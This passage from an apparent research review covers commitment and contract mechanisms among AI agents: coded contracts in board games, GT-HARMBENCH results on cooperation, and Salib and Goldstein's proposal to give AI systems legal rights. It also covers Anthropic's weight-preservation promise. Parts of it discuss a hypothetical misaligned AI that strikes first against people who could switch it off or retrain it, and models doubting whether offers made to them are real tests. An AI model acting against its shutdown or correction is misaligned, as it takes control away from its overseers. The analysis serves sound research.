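This comparison doesn't show that code enforces contracts better than a judge, because the two versions also differed in other ways. Only the coded version gave the players a short written statement to approve. A judge who enforced such a statement might do just as well.

Across all the boards, coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, the weaker player scored 68% more with a coded contract, while the stronger player's score did not change significantly. The stronger player therefore had little reason to sign, although models accepted contracts 86% of the time. In a third version, instead of paying for squares, players promised each other a share of their points for finishing. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was promised anything.

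Wyse and colleagues expect coded terms to do less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome. The players in their game also didn't need to find an honest referee, because the program tracked where they were and how many chips they had.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

Language models behave differently when a game comes with a story. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios based on six simple games and a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models reached the best outcome for the group in 61% of all scenarios and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. In those dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. The near-total defection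 that Tewolde and colleagues found without any arrangement may therefore be due in large part to their presenting the games without a story.

Cobben and colleagues then gave six of the models scenarios with added text describing one of five arrangements: an exchange of messages, a binding agreement with no penalty, a binding agreement that penalised anyone who broke it, payments between the players, or a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each player. Without the added text, the models had reached the best outcome 62% of the time. All five arrangements raised that rate, from a gain of 3 percentage points for agreements without a penalty to 31 for a mediator, with penalties in between.

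The result in the game of chicken was worse than the average. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Agreements without a penalty raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. When models read that the other driver would swerve, they often drove straight on.

The penalties in this experiment existed only as text in a prompt, and no model lost anything by breaking an agreement. The results suggest that models take a penalty into account when they read about one. They don't show whether an agent would believe another agent's claim that a penalty exists, or how it would behave once it found that nobody enforced it.

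### Promises made to an AI system

People may also want an AI system to believe their promises. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider capable systems whose goals differ from ours. If people can switch off or retrain such a system at will, and it could seriously harm them, each side may think it safer to act first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and propose giving such systems enforceable rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then trade, and each would have something to lose by attacking the other.

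The argument for giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to sue, resembles Schelling's point that corporations can borrow because lenders can sue them. People who want a system's help would gain if the system could sue them, because their offers would be believable. But people would still write the laws and could repeal them, so the system would face the same doubt as an oil company that expects a new tax. The rights would also let a system with dangerous goals acquire money and influence.

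Some promises to AI systems already exist. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. The company has put its reputation behind these promises, but models cannot enforce them.

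A model would find it hard even to check whether the company had kept its promise. It can't inspect the company's storage, and much of what it knows about the promise comes from text that the company chose or could alter. Because researchers often test models with invented situations, a model also has reason to doubt that any particular offer is real. Once retired, it is no longer running and can't notice a breach. An independent trustee could hold a copy of the weights, regularly compare it with a published fingerprint, and have the right to sue if the company broke its promise. The model would still have to trust what it read about the trustee, but the trustee could act after the model was retired.
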